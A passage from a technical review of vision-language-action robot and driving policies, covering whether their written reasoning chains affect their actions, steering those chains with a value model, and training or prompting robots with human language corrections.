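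In an invented example, the policy has written "the gripper is now" and is choosing between "holding", with probability 0.7, and "above", with 0.3. The value model gives the chain a 47.5% chance of being correct after "holding" and 52.5% after "above", which are log-odds of about −0.1 and +0.1. With β at 10, the weights become 0.7 · e⁻¹ ≈ 0.26 and 0.3 · e¹ ≈ 0.82. Scaling them to sum to 1 gives "above" a probability of 76%. A small difference in the value model's estimates can therefore reverse the policy's choice.

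The policy's weights don't change. The policy continues from the edited text as if it had generated that text itself, then computes its actions in the usual way.

### More accurate reasoning, same success rate

Steering made DeepThinkVLA's reasoning more accurate. The share of correct claims about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, and the share of correct action choices rose from 68.8% to 85.9%. In one scene, the policy wrote without steering that it was holding a moka pot and should put it on the stove, although its gripper was empty. With steering, it wrote that the gripper was above the pot and should grasp it.

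An AI model judged which claims were correct, and the value model had learned from labels made in a similar way. Some of the gain may therefore come from the policy learning to make claims that this kind of model labels correct, even when they are wrong. This is unlikely to explain all of the gain, since it is fairly easy to check in an image whether the gripper is empty.

The researchers then ran the policy with and without steering on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the lighting, textures and surrounding objects in the LIBERO tasks. Over 1,509 episodes, the success rate was 78.9% without steering and 78.3% with it. Steering turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures, about the split you would expect by chance. The true effect probably lies between a loss of two points and a gain of one, so a large benefit is very unlikely, at least on this benchmark.

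The researchers also checked whether the gripper's movements matched the text. Before steering, when a chain included an intention to grasp or release, the gripper moved that way during the next ten steps in 9.0% of cases and the opposite way in 14.9%. In the rest, it moved by no more than two millimeters. Steering raised the share of cases with matching movement to 14.0% and lowered the share with opposite movement to 10.4%.

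These percentages probably understate how well the actions match the text. A chain can include "pick up the cream cheese" while the arm is still approaching and the gripper doesn't need to close yet. Also, nearly a third of the action choices were wrong before steering, so moving against the text was sometimes correct. Even so, the steered policy's actions went against its stated intention almost as often as they followed it.

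### Replacing the chain with gibberish

To find out why better reasoning hadn't helped, Karnik and colleagues replaced the reasoning chain with other text in 100 episodes. One version contained true reasoning. Four others each reversed one kind of claim and left the rest alone, for example by changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding". One control used gibberish, and the other had no chain.

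| Chain | Success |
|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% |
| True reasoning | 89% |
| Grasp state reversed | 87% |
| Object identity changed | 87% |
| Spatial claims reversed | 88% |
| Action choice reversed | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| No chain | 91% |

The policy did as well with gibberish as with true reasoning. None of the differences from its own chain of reasoning is statistically clear, but with 100 episodes, the test could miss an effect of several points.

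In 19–27% of the action chunks with an edited chain, the edit changed the gripper command from the one in the original rollout. But these changes depended little on the text's meaning. Telling the policy to release instead of grasp changed the gripper command less often than gibberish did, and no edit clearly changed how close the gripper came to the target.

### Why the two results differ

The results disagree partly because the instructions differed. In the experiments by Karnik and colleagues, the instruction always named the right goal, so the policy could do without the chain. Yin and colleagues had already found that hiding the chain barely lowered success on the ordinary LIBERO tasks, from 96.8% to 96.5%. A more accurate chain can't add much if hiding it has so little effect. Trinh and colleagues left the goal out of the instruction, so the policy could get it only from the chain.

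This explains why one study found a large gain and the other found none. It doesn't explain why renaming objects in the chain did so much damage in one study and no detectable damage in the other, since the instruction was correct in both cases.

Whether the robot's actions follow an edit also depends on the kind of claim being edited. Trinh and colleagues compared renaming objects with six other ways of corrupting the chain, including shuffling sentences and reversing directions, and renaming did the most damage. This makes sense because the images often show whether the gripper is holding something, but they can't show which object the user wants. TRUST mainly improved claims about the grasp and the next action. Claims about object identity were already 94.4% correct, and steering did not improve them. TRUST may therefore have corrected the parts of the chain that the policy relies on least.

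The results also depend on the choice of tasks. LIBERO has four sets of tasks, and in three of them the scene reveals much more of the goal than in the fourth. The table shows how many percentage points the policy's success rate fell when Trinh and colleagues renamed its objects in an earlier run, and when Yin and colleagues gave it a random chain.

| Task set | What only language can tell the policy | Objects renamed | Random chain |
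|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The whole task | 19.3 | 36.6 |
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls to move | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Long | Very little | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| Object | Which object to put in the basket | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| Average | | 8.4 | 11.8 |

In both columns, most of the damage was on the Goal tasks. These made up only about a quarter of the 1,509 episodes in the steering experiment, so an effect limited to them would be hard to see in the total.

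Changing the object in the chain raised success by one point in the substitution test, with a 95% interval from −5 to +7. If the 100 episodes were spread evenly over the four task sets, chance is unlikely to explain the remaining difference, because an average loss of 8 points lies outside that interval. The results would be compatible if few of the episodes were Goal tasks, since the average loss on the other three sets was just under 5 points.

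The effect of a wrong name may also depend on whether the named object is in the scene. Trinh and colleagues looked at five episodes in which the instruction was to turn on the stove but the chain named something else. The robot still succeeded in the three where the named object was absent. In the other two, the chain named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it. Five episodes of one task are weak evidence, but if the pattern holds, a test that mostly names absent objects would understate the chain's influence.

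The two studies may also have used different versions of the policy. Karnik and colleagues used the one trained with reinforcement learning, while Trinh and colleagues describe theirs only as the released checkpoint. The random-chain results in the table seem to come from the policy before reinforcement learning, because the score on the Long tasks with a normal chain matches that version's score. The policy in the table lost about 12 points with random text, while the one trained with reinforcement learning lost nothing with gibberish.

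One possible reason is that the policy learned to ignore its own text while practicing. If about a third of its claims about the grasp are wrong and only success earns a reward, ignoring those claims is a good strategy. This is speculative, because the benchmarks differed and a random chain may not be equivalent to gibberish.

Yin and colleagues have evidence to the contrary. When they changed how the robot's joints could move, the policy trained by imitation alone lost 32.0 points, about as many as π0-FAST, which doesn't reason. The version trained with reinforcement learning lost 24.4 points with its reasoning chain and 27.7 without it. They conclude that reinforcement learning made the chain useful for choosing actions. But hiding the chain increased the loss by only 3.3 points, so most of the improvement over imitation alone remained without it.

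Running the same edits on both versions, and reporting the results separately for each task set, would settle much of this. Until someone does, the most likely explanation is that DeepThinkVLA uses its chain mainly to select the target object, and mainly when the instruction and the image leave that open. Correcting an object's name in this policy's chain should therefore help more than correcting a claim about the gripper. If the instruction is also wrong, it needs correcting, because a correct chain made up for only about half of the damage from a wrong instruction.

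Other policies may follow the two texts to different degrees. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier test of GraspVLA in which the chain and the instruction described different tasks. GraspVLA carried out the chain's task in 94% of trials and the instruction's task in none.

### A driving policy that responds to its text

Karnik and colleagues also tried TRUST on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving policy that writes a short explanation before it plans the car's path. Steering raised the share of correct explanations from 75.9% to 90.0%. When a second AI model judged a sample of 100 scenes, the gain was similar, from 67.8% to 79.5%.

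This time the behavior improved as well. The researchers tested the policy in a driving simulator and looked separately at the 300 hardest clips, where the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 meters from the path a real driver took. The share of these clips with a collision fell from 15.3% (46 clips) to 10.7% (32 clips).

Across all 888 clips, the collision rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3% (from 144 clips to 136), which could be chance. Collisions outside the hard set must therefore have risen slightly, from 98 to 104, so the benefit was limited to the clips where the policy had done badly.

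Some of those clips may have been on the hard list through bad luck, so a second unsteered run on them would also have gone better. A comparison method, in which the policy wrote four complete explanations and the one the value model rated highest was used, gives some idea of how much this matters. The car's largest distance from the real driver's path fell from 67.3 to 61.7 meters with this method and to 59.6 meters with TRUST, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on steering individual tokens. But the comparison method left collisions at 15.3%, so the drop in collisions with TRUST is harder to attribute to luck in choosing the clips.

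There is also some direct evidence that the car acts on the text. With steering, the policy wrote more than twice as many statements about braking on the hard clips, and the total slowing after those statements nearly tripled. This is a correlation, since a policy that is about to brake may also be more likely to mention braking. In one scene, the policy wrote that it should continue because the light was green, but the car's signal was a yellow left-turn arrow. When the researchers replaced this text with text that mentioned the yellow arrow and called for a stop, the policy slowed the car.

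The researchers didn't run the full set of substitutions, including reversed claims and gibberish, on Alpamayo, so it's hard to say how much of the difference between the two policies comes from the policies themselves and how much from the tasks.

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, used 200 scenes to compare versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning, with a person judging whether each explanation fitted the scene. The later version often planned a better path even when its explanation was no better, and sometimes when the explanation was worse. Better driving after training therefore isn't evidence that the policy has learned to use its reasoning. The finding is consistent with the steering result, because a policy can respond to its text and still improve in ways that don't depend on it.

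### Making the actions match the text

Several groups have tried to bring a policy's actions into line with its text. Foutter and colleagues point out that even when the actions match the text, this doesn't prove they depend on it, since the policy may still choose its actions from the image alone. They define reasoning as faithful only if the car turns right when someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right".

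They consider that kind of test impractical to use as a training signal. Instead, they trained a model called Pinocchio to check whether each part of the reasoning fits the part before it and whether the planned path fits the stated decision and its justification, then used its scores as a reward. The resulting policy responded to unusual changes in a scene 1.6 times as much as a leading existing policy. The researchers made those changes by editing the camera images, so the result doesn't show whether the policy would follow a person's edits to the text.

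*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) filters the policy's actions without changing the policy itself. After the policy writes its plan for the next step, the system samples up to ten action sequences and simulates how each would end. A vision-language model compares the simulated results with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence whose result matches the plan. If the plan is to pick up the soup, the system rejects a sequence that ends with the cream cheese in the gripper.

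On new combinations of familiar tasks, this method raised success by up to 15 percentage points over earlier methods. With a changed background and camera position, it succeeded in 45% of trials, more than 17 points ahead of the next best method. It can only choose among movements that the policy proposes, so it fails if all of them are wrong. The experiments used exact copies of the simulated world to predict outcomes, but a real robot would need a learned model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings.

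Wu and colleagues tested the filter only with plans that the policy wrote itself. It could also check actions against a plan that a person had edited, which would be particularly useful when the policy tends to drift back to its old target.

Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, change the text used for training. Their method, R&B-EnCoRe, keeps the parts of a reasoning chain that help predict what the demonstrator did. It first trains a model on chains with random parts missing. The model learns to write a chain and an action from the scene, and also to write a chain in hindsight when it already knows the action. For each demonstration, it then proposes several chains in hindsight and gives each one a weight:

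w(Z) = p(Z, A | C) / q(Z | C, A)

Here C is the scene and the task, A is the demonstrator's action and Z is the chain. The numerator is the probability that the model would write this chain and then choose A without being given A in advance. The denominator is the probability of proposing the chain when given A. Dividing by it keeps the method from favoring chains just because they are easy to propose. The method picks one chain at random, with higher-weighted chains more likely, and trains a new policy on the chains it picked.

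On 90 simulated LIBERO tasks, the new policy succeeded in 79.5% of trials, compared with 78.6% for a policy trained on full reasoning chains and 75.9% for one without reasoning. The gain over full chains is small, but the new chains were half as long. The method mostly kept the movement, the gripper position and the subtask, and usually dropped the list of visible objects. This broadly agrees with the Xiaomi study, where writing out the movement helped and object boxes did not.

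The main experiments did not include edits by people. The method can also limit such edits, because a user can't correct the screwdriver's location if the policy no longer writes it.

*From Reasoning to Action* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of edited text. Its method, CoRAct, trains the policy to carry out the movement it has written in its reasoning chain. The chain states how far the gripper should move and turn, whether it should open or close, and where it should end up in the camera image. The policy generates eight possible actions from the same chain. Each action earns a reward for matching the written movement, and another if a predicted image of the result shows the gripper in the right place. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce actions like those that scored well.

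The gripper command matched the text in 69.8% of cases before this training and 91.8% afterwards. The average error in the gripper's movement fell from 4.0 to 1.7 millimeters. Success rates rose less, from 47.5% to 51.8% on VLABench and from 73.5% to 75.5% on RoboCasa, another set of simulated tasks. Following the text more closely doesn't help when the policy's own text is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also had an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, watch the robot and rewrite the chain when the chain was wrong. The table shows the results on two difficult tasks.

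| Policy | Insert a flower | Handle a chemistry tube |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24% | 22% |
| Trained to follow its text | 26% | 30% |
| Ordinary training, corrected text | 52% | 40% |
| Trained to follow its text, corrected text | 66% | 52% |

Corrections helped both policies a lot, which is good evidence that their actions depend on the text. The text states the movement itself, unlike DeepThinkVLA's chains, so a correction can be carried out in fewer ways. Corrections also seemed to help more after the extra training, adding 40 points rather than 28 on the flower task and 22 rather than 18 on the tube task. If each figure comes from 50 trials, as in the paper's other VLABench tests, differences that small could be due to chance.

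None of these experiments had people make the corrections. That might not be easy with CoRAct, because its chain gives the movement as numbers, which are harder for a person to supply than a phrase like "move arm left".

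## Training a policy on the corrections it received

A live correction fixes one rollout, but the robot will probably repeat the mistake in the next similar scene. In *correction training*, developers update the policy on recorded corrections so that it learns to make them itself. RT-H and YAY Robot both do this with a variant of DAgger, an algorithm from 2011 that trains a policy on the situations its own actions lead to.

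### DAgger and its human-gated form

A policy that learns by imitation is trained only on situations its demonstrators encountered. After a small error, the camera image differs slightly from those in the training data, which makes another error more likely. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and the policy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake at each step. If it recovered immediately from every mistake, it would make an average of 0.1 wrong moves per rollout. But if every move after a mistake is also wrong, the average rises to about five, and doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples it.

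Extra demonstrations are an inefficient remedy, because skilled demonstrators rarely end up where a failing robot does. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), by Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Andrew Bagnell, collects data where the robot goes:

1. Run the current policy and record what it observes.
2. Ask an expert which action would have been right at each moment.
3. Add these observations and actions to all the earlier training data.
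4. Retrain the policy on the combined data, then start again.

The second step is easy if the expert is a computer program but hard for a person. *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) points out that people steer by reacting to what they see and feel. Without that feedback, they label recorded moments poorly, and their labels can make the policy worse.

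Human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, solved this problem in 2019 by letting the person act instead of annotate. The person watches the robot, takes over by teleoperation when it starts to go wrong, and then hands back control. It is "human-gated" because the person decides when to step in. The policy learns from what the person did while in control.

Later variants use the recording differently. *Intervention-weighted regression* also trains on the robot's own movements, but gives them less weight than the person's. Sirius, from 2022, drops the moments just before the person took over, because people need time to react and the robot was probably already making its mistake. When Liu and colleagues compared the three methods on four simulated tasks, HG-DAgger averaged 79% success, intervention-weighted regression 86% and Sirius 87%.

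### Phrases instead of actions

RT-H and YAY Robot keep the human gate but change the label. The person supplies a phrase, and the high-level policy learns to predict that phrase. Shi and colleagues describe this as HG-DAgger for a policy whose actions are language commands. Training looks for the high-level policy π_h that maximises

average of log π_h(z | o, g) over all (o, g, z) in D ∪ D_corr

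Here D is the original data and D_corr contains the corrections, each with an observation o, a task g and the person's phrase z. YAY Robot's high-level policy doesn't receive g. The procedure is as follows:

1. While a person corrects the robot, the software saves the camera images together with the person's phrase.
2. The developers discard recordings that they don't want the policy to imitate.
3. They mix the rest with the original training data, so that the policy keeps its existing abilities.
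4. They train the policy to predict the phrases, but not the movements that followed.
5. They put the updated policy back on the robot and, if necessary, collect more corrections.

Suppose RT-H is about to lower the oatmeal packet beside the bowl, and the operator overrides it with "move arm left" for 12 time steps. This produces 12 training examples. The input for each is the image from that time step and the question of what skill the robot should use for the task, and the correct answer is "move arm left". After training, the model should assign this phrase a higher probability when the image shows a packet to the right of the bowl.

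Training leaves out the movements because the low-level policy produced them. It moved left when the operator typed the phrase, so it already has that skill and only needs the high-level policy to output the phrase.

Belkhale and colleagues expect phrases to take less data to learn than movements, because there are far fewer phrases. RT-H also often ranks several reasonable phrases near the top for a single image, so the right phrase may have been a close second, and training on the correction may only have to change the order.

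### How the two systems differ

| | RT-H | YAY Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 30 episodes for each of eight tasks | 2,028 segments for bag packing, 292 for trail mix, 348 for plate cleaning |
| Filter | Successful episodes only | None described |
| Images labeled | During the correction | Also the two seconds before it |
| Low-level policy | Shares its weights with the high-level policy | Separate and frozen |
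| Rounds | One | Three for bag packing and trail mix, two for plate cleaning |

RT-H uses one model for phrases and movements, so training it on phrases can also change how it moves. To limit this, Belkhale and colleagues continued to train it on the original phrase and movement examples. Half of the training examples were from the model's web data, 23% each were phrases and movements from the demonstrations, and 4% were corrections.

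The demonstrations outnumber the corrections by about 300 to 1, so each correction appeared about 50 times as often as a demonstrated phrase (4/23 × 300 ≈ 52). The model's error on held-out recordings stayed stable, although putting so much weight on so few examples could have made it worse at other tasks.

YAY Robot avoids this risk because its low-level policy does not change. There were only 4–11% as many corrections as segments in the original data.

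The success filter keeps RT-H from learning phrases that didn't help. It discards little data when corrected rollouts nearly always succeed. In YAY Robot's bag packing, at least half of the corrected rollouts failed to get all three items into the bag, so the same filter would have discarded many useful corrections from the earlier stages.

The two seconds before an intervention are valuable because that is when the robot goes wrong. Sirius has to discard this period because the recorded movements are suspect. YAY Robot records no movements for correction training, so it can keep the images and label them with the person's command. The high-level policy then learns to issue the command slightly earlier than the person did. Because the interval is fixed, some of these images may come from before the command was appropriate.

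### What RT-H gained

After training on the corrected phrases, RT-H succeeded in 63% of its trials without help, up from 40%. A version trained on both the phrases and the robot's movements during the corrections gained only 9 points. For comparison, Belkhale and colleagues collected teleoperated corrections for RT-2, the VLA without a language step, and trained it on them with intervention-weighted regression. Its success rate fell from 25% to 13%.

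Each policy had 80 trials, ten for each of the eight tasks. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the rounded success rates.

| Policy and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| RT-H, corrected phrases | 40% (30–51%) | 63% (52–72%) |
| RT-H, phrases and movements | 40% (30–51%) | 49% (38–60%) |
| RT-2, teleoperated corrections | 25% (17–35%) | 13% (7–22%) |

The first two intervals, 30–51% and 52–72%, do not overlap. If training had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. The size of the gain is much less certain, since anything from about 7 to 37 points fits the data. The intervals also don't include variation between training runs, and a second run on the same corrections could give a somewhat better or worse policy.

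The 9-point gain from training on phrases and movements could be chance, and so could the 14-point gap between the two versions of RT-H. But training on the movements could plausibly do harm. They came from RT-H's own low-level policy, so the model learns to copy its own output, including its flaws. In the jar-closing task, the robot had made very small movements after grasping the lid, and the version trained on them began to produce movements close to zero at that point.

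With phrase training, the robot got worse at only one of the eight tasks, placing the oatmeal packet in the bowl. It usually grasped the packet and then kept predicting "close gripper". Belkhale and colleagues suspect that this phrase was slightly too common among the corrections.

The correction interface may contribute to this kind of problem. If the operator is slow to change the phrase after the gripper has closed, the delay adds more "close gripper" examples, and training gives each one 50 times the usual weight. The images hardly change once the packet is in the gripper, so the model gets little visual evidence that this step is over. RT-H occasionally got stuck in the same way even before correction training. A developer can at least see from the predicted phrase what the robot is stuck on, which would not be possible with a policy that had no intermediate text.

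### Phrases against teleoperation

Belkhale and colleagues write that training on phrases outperforms intervention-weighted regression "by 50%", which is the difference between RT-H's final success rate of 63% and RT-2's of 13%. That difference includes the 15-point lead RT-H had before either policy was trained on corrections. Comparing how much each policy's success rate changed is fairer, as the researchers also say. RT-H gained 23 points and RT-2 lost 12, a difference of 35 points.

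The drop in RT-2's success is only just larger than chance would explain. The data fit anything from a loss of 24 points to no change, so the teleoperated corrections almost certainly didn't produce a gain like RT-H's. But this doesn't establish that phrases are better in general:

- The two policies made different mistakes, so people corrected different things.
- There was only one round, while DAgger normally uses several.
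- Thirty episodes per task is very little for learning movements, especially alongside 100,000 demonstrations.
- A person driving the arm with a virtual-reality controller may move it quite differently from the original demonstrators, and the policy then has to reconcile two styles.

A more informative experiment would train RT-H itself on teleoperated corrections. The version trained on phrases and movements can't replace that experiment, because the robot generated those movements itself rather than a person teleoperating it.

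Language corrections and teleoperated corrections also teach different things. A language correction can only produce movements that the low-level policy can already make. If an operator asks for "move arm left" and the arm overshoots the bowl, no label in the recording shows the policy how to stop in time. Belkhale and colleagues note that this can make language corrections slower and more frustrating than teleoperation, though it rarely happened on familiar tasks. Teleoperation can teach the policy a new movement if it provides enough examples.

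### What YAY Robot gained

Shi and colleagues report that correction training increased performance "from 15% to 45%". These are the smallest and largest gains at any stage of any task, as with the paper's figure for live corrections. The paper also gives a 20% higher success rate than before training, which is more representative because a gain of 20 points lies within the range of gains for each of the three tasks.

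The ranges in the last column below are the original success rates plus the reported gains, which were 20–45 points for bag packing, 15–20 for trail mix and 15–25 for plate cleaning.

| Task and stage | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Bag: one item | 65% | 85–100% |
| Bag: two items | 20% | 40–65% |
| Bag: three items | 0% | 20–45% |
| Trail mix: one ingredient | 55% | 70–75% |
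| Trail mix: two ingredients | 35% | 50–55% |
| Trail mix: three ingredients | 20% | 35–40% |
| Plate: plate and sponge ready | 85% | 100% |
| Plate: candies removed | 60% | 85% |

With 20 trials per evaluation, some of these changes are weak evidence by themselves. For three ingredients of trail mix, successes rose from 4 to 7 or 8, which could easily be luck. The stages within a task also aren't independent. But success rose at every stage of three separate tasks, and it would be surprising if that were all chance.

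For bag packing, the robot's success rates at packing one, two and three items rose with each of the three rounds of corrections. Shi and colleagues chart these rates but don't give the numbers for each round. After the last round, the robot's success rate was close to its rate with a person correcting it live.

As intended, the high-level policy also began to issue corrections, which it had rarely done before training. It issued "open the gripper wider" before the robot tried a grasp again, "rotate the right gripper clockwise" to insert an item, and "wiggle" when something caught on the bag.

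The change is clearest in plate cleaning, where the policy issued more commands to clean the left, right and bottom of the plate. A map of where the sponge wiped showed that it covered more of the surface. This links the higher score to the new commands more directly than the success rates do, because the robot removed candies from the areas the policy now sent it to.

### Why live success approximates the limit

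Training on corrections changes the commands but not the robot's ability to carry them out, so the low-level policy still limits how often the robot succeeds. The success rate with live corrections is an estimate of the highest rate this training could achieve.

In plate cleaning, training produced the same range of gains as live correction, so little was left to gain. In bag packing, the ranges were also close, at 20–45 points from training and 25–50 from live correction. For these two tasks, as Shi and colleagues conclude, improving the low-level policy would probably have helped more than collecting more corrections.

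The conclusion fits the trail mix task less well. Live corrections added at least 30 points at every stage, while training added at most 20, so the high-level policy still had room to improve. One possible reason is that a person can interrupt just before the robot spills the nuts, but the high-level policy chooses a command only every four seconds.

RT-H had even more room to improve. Its success rate with live corrections was nearly perfect, so one round of training recovered only a little over a third of the gain from live correction. More rounds or more episodes might have helped, but the researchers didn't test this.

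### Turning a sentence into new actions

OLAF (Liu et al., 2023) learns from language, but its policy maps images directly to actions, with no intermediate text for a person to edit. Instead, a language model translates the person's sentence into new action labels.

In OLAF, the user stops the robot and types what it should have done. OLAF assumes that the mistake happened in the last moments before the stop, since people take one to two seconds to react. It keeps the observations from this period but replaces the actions. Sirius discards the same period, and YAY Robot labels it with a command.

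GPT-4 chooses the replacement from a list of small movements, each along or around one axis. It also receives the user's sentence and the positions of the robot and the objects as text. In one example, the task is to pick up a nut, and the user types "You should aim at the nut to grasp it." The gripper's coordinates are (21, 3, 90) and the nut's are (−11, 13, 83). The largest gap is along the first axis, so the sensible choice is a movement of −20 on that axis. OLAF adds the chosen movement to the robot's original action at every step of the period and then retrains the policy by imitation.

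OLAF queries GPT-4 once per correction. Querying it separately for each step took about 15 times as many queries and raised success on one task from 59.0% to 60.7%, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

The researchers tested OLAF on four simulated tasks, with 50 demonstrations and 100 interrupted rollouts for each. The table gives average success rates across the tasks.

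| How the actions before the stop were labeled | Success |
|---|---|
| The robot's original actions | 46% |
| GPT-4, without the user's sentence | 55% |
| GPT-4, with a short sentence about the goal | 57% |
| GPT-4, with a detailed sentence about the direction | 64% |

Nine of the 18 points gained came from GPT-4 choosing a movement without reading any correction. It had the task and the positions of the objects, which was often enough information. Short corrections such as "Move closer to the cup" added only about two more points. Detailed ones that named a direction added about eight. A user therefore has to be almost as specific as an RT-H operator for a correction to make much difference.

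These experiments also compare OLAF with teleoperation, with every method starting from the same policy. OLAF reached 64% with language alone, while the three methods that used teleoperated corrections reached 79–87%. Adding OLAF's labels to Sirius raised its average by only about one point.

This is the opposite of the result in RT-H, but the conditions favored teleoperation. The language-only recordings ended when the user stopped the robot, whereas the teleoperated ones continued through the correction and often to the end of the task. The corrections also made up a large part of the training data for a small policy that learned one task at a time, so they weren't outweighed by 100,000 demonstrations. Finally, OLAF had to infer the movement from a sentence, whereas RT-H uses a trained low-level policy for that step.

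OLAF needs a text description of where everything is. In simulation, the software could read this from the simulator. On a real arm, a separate program estimated the objects' positions from camera images, and the developers had to write a prompt for each task. YAY Robot and RT-H need only the images.

### Tests on newer policies

No published study appears to have replicated RT-H's comparison on a current VLA by applying phrase corrections and teleoperated corrections to the same starting policy. Several experiments from 2026 test parts of that comparison.

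*OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri et al., 2026) retested HG-DAgger and a reimplementation of OLAF on π0.5 in three simulated kitchen tasks, with only five to eight corrections per task. HG-DAgger raised success by 40% when the robot started exactly where it had received a correction. The improvement didn't carry over when the objects were in new positions or the kitchen was different. OLAF generally did worse than HG-DAgger because the movements the model chose were often inaccurate.

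That is a severe test of OLAF, which originally had 100 interrupted rollouts per task. Still, it suggests that a newer model doesn't remove the method's main weakness, that words are a poor source of exact movements. Bahety and colleagues instead stored the corrections outside the policy, as rules for choosing among its proposed movements. On the task of placing a mug in a coffee machine, with objects in varying positions, this reached 84% after eight corrections. HG-DAgger reached only 28%, although it received three times as many corrections, according to a chart caption. The corrections evidently contained useful information that fine-tuning on a few movements failed to extract.

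DAgger can still work well on π0.5. *RoboPrompt* (2026) reports successive rounds on three real tasks: inserting bread, hanging a cup and pushing a ball. A person occasionally steered the robot, and the researchers filtered the rollouts and trained on them. Over the rounds, success rose and the robot needed less steering or about the same amount. Two other kinds of policy showed the same trend on the bread task. So not every policy that learns from corrected actions declines after a single round, as RT-2 did.

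None of these experiments trained a high-level policy on phrases. In the closest follow-up to YAY Robot, Ai and colleagues collected episodes of a person coaching a robot running π0.7 through unfamiliar tasks one step at a time. They then fine-tuned a copy of π0.7 to give the instructions itself. This high-level policy receives the camera images, the task and the instructions so far, so it can track which steps it has already requested.

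On five tasks, the robot performed about as well alone as it did with live coaching. Nobody teleoperated it through these tasks to produce the training data. This matches what the limit on correction training predicts, this time with a much more capable low-level policy.

The training data differed from YAY Robot's in that the person supplied every instruction, not just those needed after a mistake. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can learn a new task from spoken instructions, but not how much it learns from occasional corrections. It also had no comparison with a policy trained on teleoperated corrections.

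### Does the coaching matter, or just the practice?

A policy might improve after training on corrections simply because it has seen more successful rollouts of the task. Neither RT-H nor YAY Robot controls for this. *CoachSI* does, though its coach is a vision-language model and all of its tests are in simulation.

The coach names the next step while the robot works on a task with several steps. The researchers keep the successful rollouts and replace every coaching instruction in them with the original task instruction. If the coach said to put the croissant in the pan and then to turn on the stove, the relabeled recording shows the robot doing both in response to the full request. RT-H instead keeps the correction as the label. Replacing the coaching instructions suits a policy that receives only the task instruction and writes no text of its own.

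The policy is a *world action model*, which predicts a video of what will happen next and computes its movements from that prediction. The researchers updated only part of the video network and froze the movement network, so, as in YAY Robot, any improvement had to come from better decisions about what to do.

They then compared policies with the same amount of additional training data for each of 18 tasks. Each policy ran without a coach for 1,080 episodes in kitchens that were not in the collected rollouts.

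| Additional training data | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 47.4% |
| Human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| The policy's own successes, without a coach | 51.9% |
| Coached successes, coach sees only images | 56.8% |
| Coached successes, coach receives a text description of the scene | 59.3% |

Practice alone added 4.5 points, and coaching added up to 7.3 more, with a 95% interval of 4.0 to 10.7. A second training run gave a similar result. Coaching helped because it led to successes the policy couldn't achieve alone. About a third of the coached successes began in situations where the uncoached policy failed, and tasks with more such cases tended to improve more.

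The small gain from human demonstrations is not evidence against teleoperated corrections, because the demonstrations came from the same benchmark as the policy's original training data and didn't start from the robot's mistakes. HG-DAgger would have collected data starting from those mistakes.

Replacing the coach's instructions in the training data was essential. When the researchers kept them, the success rate was 51.7%, no better than after practice without a coach. The policy had learned what to do when someone named the next step, but nobody did that during the test.

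In *CoachSI*, the final policy did much better than the original policy did with live coaching, because training used only the successful coached episodes. With the coach giving instructions, the original policy succeeded in only 41.9% of episodes, less than it managed alone. The coach rescued some failing rollouts but diverted others that would have succeeded. Keeping only the successes helps less when the person rarely gives a bad correction, but it could matter for users who are less reliable than the operators in these studies.

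*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) removes the person from the process altogether. It trains a separate policy to choose the language that a frozen VLA receives, and it finds good language by trial and error. The value of a sequence of instructions is

Δ = expected result with the new sequence − expected result with the original instruction repeated

Trying every possible sentence on a robot would take too long, so the method only tries sentences close to a vision-language model's descriptions of the robot's behavior. The policy then learns to produce the sequences that worked best. A final calibration step makes the policy less likely to change the instruction in unfamiliar situations, and is meant to prevent the kind of harm the coach did in *CoachSI*. This method could find wording a person wouldn't think of, but it needs many trials, even when an operator might have given the same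 correction in one sentence.

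## Storing corrections as text instead of retraining

A system can keep a correction such as "grasp the cup from the top" as a written note instead of training it into the policy's weights. First, a person or program detects a failure. A person then says what to change, and a language model turns the exchange into a reusable note. When a similar task comes up, the system adds the note to the model's prompt.

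Two systems, DROC (2023) and ARCHITECT (2026), store corrections as text instead of retraining. In both, a language model writes the code that moves the robot, so the model can use a stored correction like any other text in its prompt.

### Deciding whether the plan or the skill is wrong

*Distilling and Retrieving Generalizable Knowledge for Robot Manipulation via Language Corrections* (Zha, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes DROC, in which GPT-4 splits a task into skills such as "open the drawer" and writes code for each one. The user watches the robot and interrupts when something goes wrong.

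Suppose the task is to put scissors in a closed drawer, and the robot reaches for the scissors first. The user says, "You should open the drawer first." GPT-4 classifies this as a correction to the plan and writes a new one. The gripper then misses the drawer handle, and the user says, "Move a little bit to the right" and "a bit more". These corrections concern the skill, so GPT-4 keeps the plan and writes new code for the movement.

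A correction like "a bit more" makes sense only in light of the previous one. DROC therefore asks GPT-4 whether a correction depends on the last exchange, the first one or neither, and adds only the relevant history to the prompt.

Once the skill or plan succeeds, GPT-4 decides what kinds of knowledge could help with other tasks and extracts them from the history. The correction to the plan becomes a general rule that the robot can hold only one thing at a time. For the drawer, DROC stores the grasp position and the pulling distance. It can reuse the grasp on another day, when the words "a bit more" that led to it would no longer be useful.

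To find a stored note, GPT-4 first picks out earlier tasks with a similar meaning. The software then compares images of the objects and chooses the closest match. If the robot has learned to open one drawer by its knob and another by a horizontal handle, the instruction "open the bottom drawer" matches both notes, and only the image shows which grasp to use.

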